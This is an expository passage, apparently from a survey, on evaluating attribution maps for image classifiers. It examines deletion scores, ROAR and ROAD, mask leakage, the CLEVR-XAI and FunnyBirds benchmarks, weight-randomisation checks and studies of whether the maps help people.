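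For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, even though people would find that implausible. They would find a map of the wolf's face more plausible, but it would be wrong and would encourage them to trust a bad classifier. Larger networks also rely on backgrounds. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites earlier findings that leading classifiers missed a cow on a beach and saw a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. In such cases, the pointing game and other comparisons with human outlines can score the unfaithful map higher.

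A faithful map can also be of little use. *OMENN* (2024) introduces a method whose maps, according to the paper, look noisy but show precisely how each pixel influences the class score. Even if that is true, a reader may not be able to use thousands of scattered dots to predict how the network will classify another photograph.

### Why deletion scores favour some maps

Suppose a network recognises a penguin by its black back and white belly, and its response is 0.9 when both are visible. Covering the back with black barely changes the image, so the response only falls to 0.8, while covering the belly with black lowers it to 0.3. With a white fill, the two numbers swap. Occlusion therefore ranks the belly as more important when the fill is black and the back as more important when it is white.

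If the back and belly each fill half of the picture, the deletion scores are as follows (lower is better):

| Map | Deletion with black | Deletion with white |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion with white | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Each map scores best when the test uses the same fill as the method that produced it. The test is circular because its first step repeats the measurement used to make the map. Masks from the deletion game have an even more direct advantage, since the search for them minimises the network's response after removal, which the deletion score then measures. The insertion score favours masks from the preservation game in the same way.

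Gradient methods don't remove any of the input to make their maps, so a deletion test is a more independent check on them than on RISE or occlusion, which use a similar intervention. The test is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of map.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) offers some evidence from real networks. It modifies both RISE and the deletion score to cope better with unfamiliar images, calling the new versions RISE+ and Deletion+. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE+ improves on RISE by 14% on the ordinary deletion score and by 25% on Deletion+. The absolute gains are nearly equal, at 0.057 and 0.064, and the percentages differ mainly because Deletion+ gives lower scores overall. The difference in percentages is therefore weak evidence that a method does best on its own test. The paper's occlusion result is stronger evidence, since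 the modified version's advantage appears mainly on Deletion+.

Making the map with one fill and testing it with several others is an easy precaution. It removes the most direct form of circularity, although a new fill can still disturb the network in its own way. Adding a random ranking to the comparison, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does, also helps by showing how much of the drop would occur anyway.

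### Do the scores agree with one another?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested the scores themselves with methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank people in the same order. A score that gives inconsistent results cannot be a good measure of faithfulness, although a consistent score may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a score that ranked methods alphabetically would give the same order for every image.

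They used one convolutional network, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all 10,000 test images. They graded four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. Their main score is the average drop in the response over L deletions:

(1 / (L + 1)) · Σ (f(x) − f(x after k deletions))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L. They deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, and replaced them with either the average value of the dataset or a random colour. If the most relevant pixels go first, a large drop is good. If the least relevant go first, a small drop is good.

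The ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average value, while a version of SHAP ranked highest with random colours. The order of deletion affected the ranking even more. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed it, and the edge detector did best, although it never uses the network. The edge detector gives low scores to plain areas, where replacing a few pixels with the average value removes little information.

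Negative scores explain part of the reversal. SHAP and gradient × input give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence against the class, so deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first should raise the response. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the response could hardly increase. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

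Schlegel and Hänsch describe a related problem for maps with negative scores. If such a map is faithful, deleting parts of the image from the highest score to the lowest should first make the prediction worse, then leave it level, and finally improve it as the counter-evidence disappears. The best map should then have a medium area under the curve instead of the smallest. Their flood images with very little water followed this pattern when they used the class mean to produce the map.

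Tomsett and colleagues also measured how consistently each score ranked the methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which always ranked near one end, the highest value fell to 0.37. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with random colours, alpha was at most 0.13.

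Alpha can be low even when a score is sound, because one method may be better for large objects and another for small ones. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these checks, treats identical rankings across images as the ideal. Identical rankings would make it easier to choose a method, but there is no reason to expect a perfectly accurate score to produce them. Still, when agreement is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to how good its map of the next image will be.

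For the SHAP maps, scores from the two deletion orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large drop is good in one order and bad in the other, so SHAP tended to do badly in one test on the same images where it did well in the other. This assumes that Tomsett and colleagues did not reverse one of the signs, and they do not mention doing so. Perhaps the network changes its label easily for some images, whichever pixels are deleted. If so, the scores partly measure how fragile an image is.

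The study covers one small network and does not include occlusion, LIME or RISE. Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that these scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate lost information from unfamiliar inputs. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

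1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a map is better, removing the pixels it highlights should reduce accuracy more. However, the size of the loss also depends on whether the network is retrained. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a fill value, but reached 63.53% after retraining on such images. More than four fifths of the original drop therefore disappeared once the network had learned to handle the fill.

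Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of gradient-based methods on three datasets. They made 540 altered datasets, some of which kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back) and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking. The variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

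However, retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a map correctly shows that the wolf classifier relies on snow. If we remove the snow from every photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the wolves, and its accuracy may not fall. The map would then score poorly on ROAR even though it is correct. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how one particular network behaves.

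Hooker and colleagues recognise that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant evidence can keep accuracy high even when the ranking is good. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also test several removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone. This helps if the map ranks all the copies highly, but not with the wolf classifier, because a faithful map of that network need not rank the animal highly.

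### When the mask gives away the answer

Retraining also introduces a new problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a perfect map causes the whole object to be removed. The grey patch that replaces the object shows where it was, so the retrained network can still be right every time, and under ROAR the map would appear to have missed the evidence.

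Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy of the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the altered image provides beyond the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

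In the left-or-right example, the first term is 0 because the object is gone, and the second is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the fill hid the mask completely, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, which is the correct value.

In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

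Their remedy makes the mask harder to detect. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with those directly beside, above or below it weighted 1/6 and those at the corners 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Finally, it adds a little noise. The table shows how this affected the agreement between rankings of eight gradient-based methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

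| Rankings compared | Fixed fill | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds for one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. More importantly, ROAD tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

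Rong and colleagues say that the leak also affected earlier tests without retraining, including the deletion score for RISE. That is less convincing, because a network that never trained on masked images has not learned which mask shapes go with which class. Missingness bias is a more likely cause of the disagreement in those tests. Interpolation may help because it produces images closer to those the network was trained on.

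Interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from the pixels that remain, as the SEAMS tests showed, so ROAD may underrate a map that marks scattered pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD's interpolation works only for images, since it relies on neighbouring values being similar.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more general bias. They altered finished maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the network, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They trace this to a bias towards blurry masks, which also appeared in ROAD and means that blurring a map can improve its score without making it more faithful. The bias arises because a speckled mask leaves neighbouring pixels that still contain much of the removed information, while a compact mask removes the whole area.

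### Combining both orders of removal

Schlegel and Hänsch report that Bluecher and colleagues (2024) evaluated the fills as well as the maps. Their R-OMS score measures how confident the network remains in the original class after part of the image is replaced. A fill that creates strange images tends to destroy this confidence whichever part it replaces, so a higher score suggests a more reliable fill.

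This is sensible for comparing fills on the same masks, but a high score does not prove that a fill removes anything. If an infill model keeps redrawing the masked train on the rails, the network stays confident because the evidence has returned.

Bluecher and colleagues also proposed a symmetric score, which takes the area under the curve when the least relevant regions are deleted first and subtracts the area when the most relevant are deleted first. If these areas are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.4. A harsher fill that lowers both areas by 0.2 leaves this score unchanged, but it improves the usual deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.3 to 0.1 even though the ranking of regions is the same.

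The damage from the fill cancels only if it is equal in both orders. In the penguin example, the black fill would still favour the map made with black. The symmetric score therefore reduces the test's dependence on the fill but does not remove it. Schulz and colleagues had already used the area between the two curves to grade information bottleneck maps. Pihlgren and Främling used the symmetric score in their 2025 comparison of segmentations and formulas.

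### Images with known answers

Researchers can also build images in which they know where the evidence must be. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark from Arras and colleagues, contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A good map should highlight that sphere and not the other objects. The correct map depends on the question, so a method cannot do well by outlining everything in the scene.

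The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For those correctly answered questions, the table gives the average share of each map's total attribution that fell on the target and on any object. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the values that contributed to it.

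| Method | On the target object | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

These results contradict ROAR, in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than chance. Arras and colleagues attribute the disagreement to retraining, which they argue moves the test too far from the original network. The preference for blurry masks may also have contributed, and the two studies used different networks and images.

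These are best-case scores because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark itself and chose the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the baseline was black instead of the average colour. Grad-CAM scored low partly because its maps are coarse, as its score rose to 0.29 when the target covered more than 1,000 pixels.

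The benchmark also assumes that the network uses only the target, although deciding that a sphere is "tiny" may require comparing it with other objects. Arras and colleagues therefore checked questions about colour separately, because an object's colour can be determined only from the object itself. The scores of the best methods hardly changed, which supports the assumption but does not prove it for every question.

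They left out perturbation methods to focus on methods that always return the same map, without random samples or a search. Plain occlusion would have met that condition, although it would be harder to test than it seems. Covering the cyan sphere in grey leaves a realistic scene, but the question then refers to an object that isn't there, and the network never saw such questions in training.

FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, uses computer-generated birds with removable parts, such as the beak or wings. Researchers can leave a part out of the image, rather than cover it with a fill, and compare the effect with the part's attribution. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, *OMENN* reports that its own method came first, barely ahead of a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. This is weak evidence that the method is better, because the lead is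 small and the result comes from the paper that introduced the method.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange several images in a grid. In one of their tests, the network is connected so that only one cell can influence the chosen output. Any attribution to another cell must therefore be wrong. The test cannot show which pixels inside the correct cell matter, but it requires no assumption about what the network has learned.

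Occlusion should pass this test almost by construction, since covering an unconnected cell cannot change the response. RISE would fail with its usual scores, because it gives a pixel with no influence the average response instead of zero. Subtracting that average would fix this without changing the ranking. A method can therefore fail because its scores don't start at zero, even when its map contains the right information.

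### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in 2018. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In another version, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. If the map stays almost the same, it can't explain what the network learned.

Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and drew a heatmap from the result would pass easily, because changing a single weight would produce a completely different map, but its maps would explain nothing. RISE and occlusion also pass almost automatically, even with an unsuitable fill or far too few masks.

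Failing the check is more informative than passing it, but what a failure means can also be disputed. Guided backpropagation failed the check and Grad-CAM passed it, yet Arras and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did much better than Grad-CAM on CLEVR-XAI. On average, 58% of guided backpropagation's attribution fell on the target and 72% on objects of any kind. About four fifths of the attribution on objects was therefore on the right one, which an edge detector that ignored the question could not achieve.

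Both findings can be true. A map may look similar after randomisation because it still follows the same outlines, while the differences between those outlines reflect the question. Guided backpropagation could then locate the right object in a simple scene and still be unreliable evidence of how the network reached its answer.

### Where perturbation methods rank

Perturbation methods do best on tests that involve removing parts of the image. RISE beat Grad-CAM on all four deletion and insertion scores reported by Petsiuk and colleagues, but those tests hide parts of the image and measure the network's output, much as RISE does. In the pointing game, extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM scored close to each other, and which did better depended on the network and dataset.

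*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) compared attribution methods on CIFAR-10 using ROAR, a retraining test. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than two information bottleneck methods. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper suggested that smooth maps may have an advantage, and one of the information bottleneck methods did about as well as the top two after its maps were smoothed. This fits the bias that Song and colleagues found, so the result is not good evidence that extremal perturbations are more faithful.

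These tests therefore do not justify a single ranking of methods. Deletion scores favour methods whose fill resembles the one used in the test, ROAR favours compact regions, and CLEVR-XAI favours maps sharp enough to isolate a small object. Leading on all three would be stronger evidence for a method, but the comparisons covered different methods, so they cannot show which method, if any, does so.

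Removal scores are still the usual evidence in recent work. Gu and colleagues (2026) and Sridhar and colleagues (2026) both relied on scores close to what their own methods optimise.

### Do the maps help people?

A faithful map may still not help people, so its usefulness has to be tested separately. The best evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. LIME's maps helped students notice that the wolf classifier relied on snow, but in Shitole and colleagues' study, students given heatmaps scored close to chance when predicting the network's confidence on partly hidden images.

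People's ratings of a map are much weaker evidence. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, participants rated a modified version of occlusion far above the original for satisfaction, trust and understanding. But a map that neatly marks whole objects could earn such ratings even if the network relied on the background. The ratings also do not show whether participants could predict what the network would do.

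Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested performance directly in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* by having people work with a classifier to label photographs, with or without attribution maps. The maps helped no more than similar training photographs did. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people working with the classifier and maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores for the maps also poorly predicted how well people and the classifier did together.

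Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps helped people understand a classifier when it was biased, when it used a strategy that non-experts would not know, and when it made mistakes. The maps helped much more in some of these situations than in others. This makes sense if a map mainly shows where the evidence is. Location is enough to reveal that a network relies on snow, but it doesn't explain why a network confused two breeds of dog despite using the right part of the animal.
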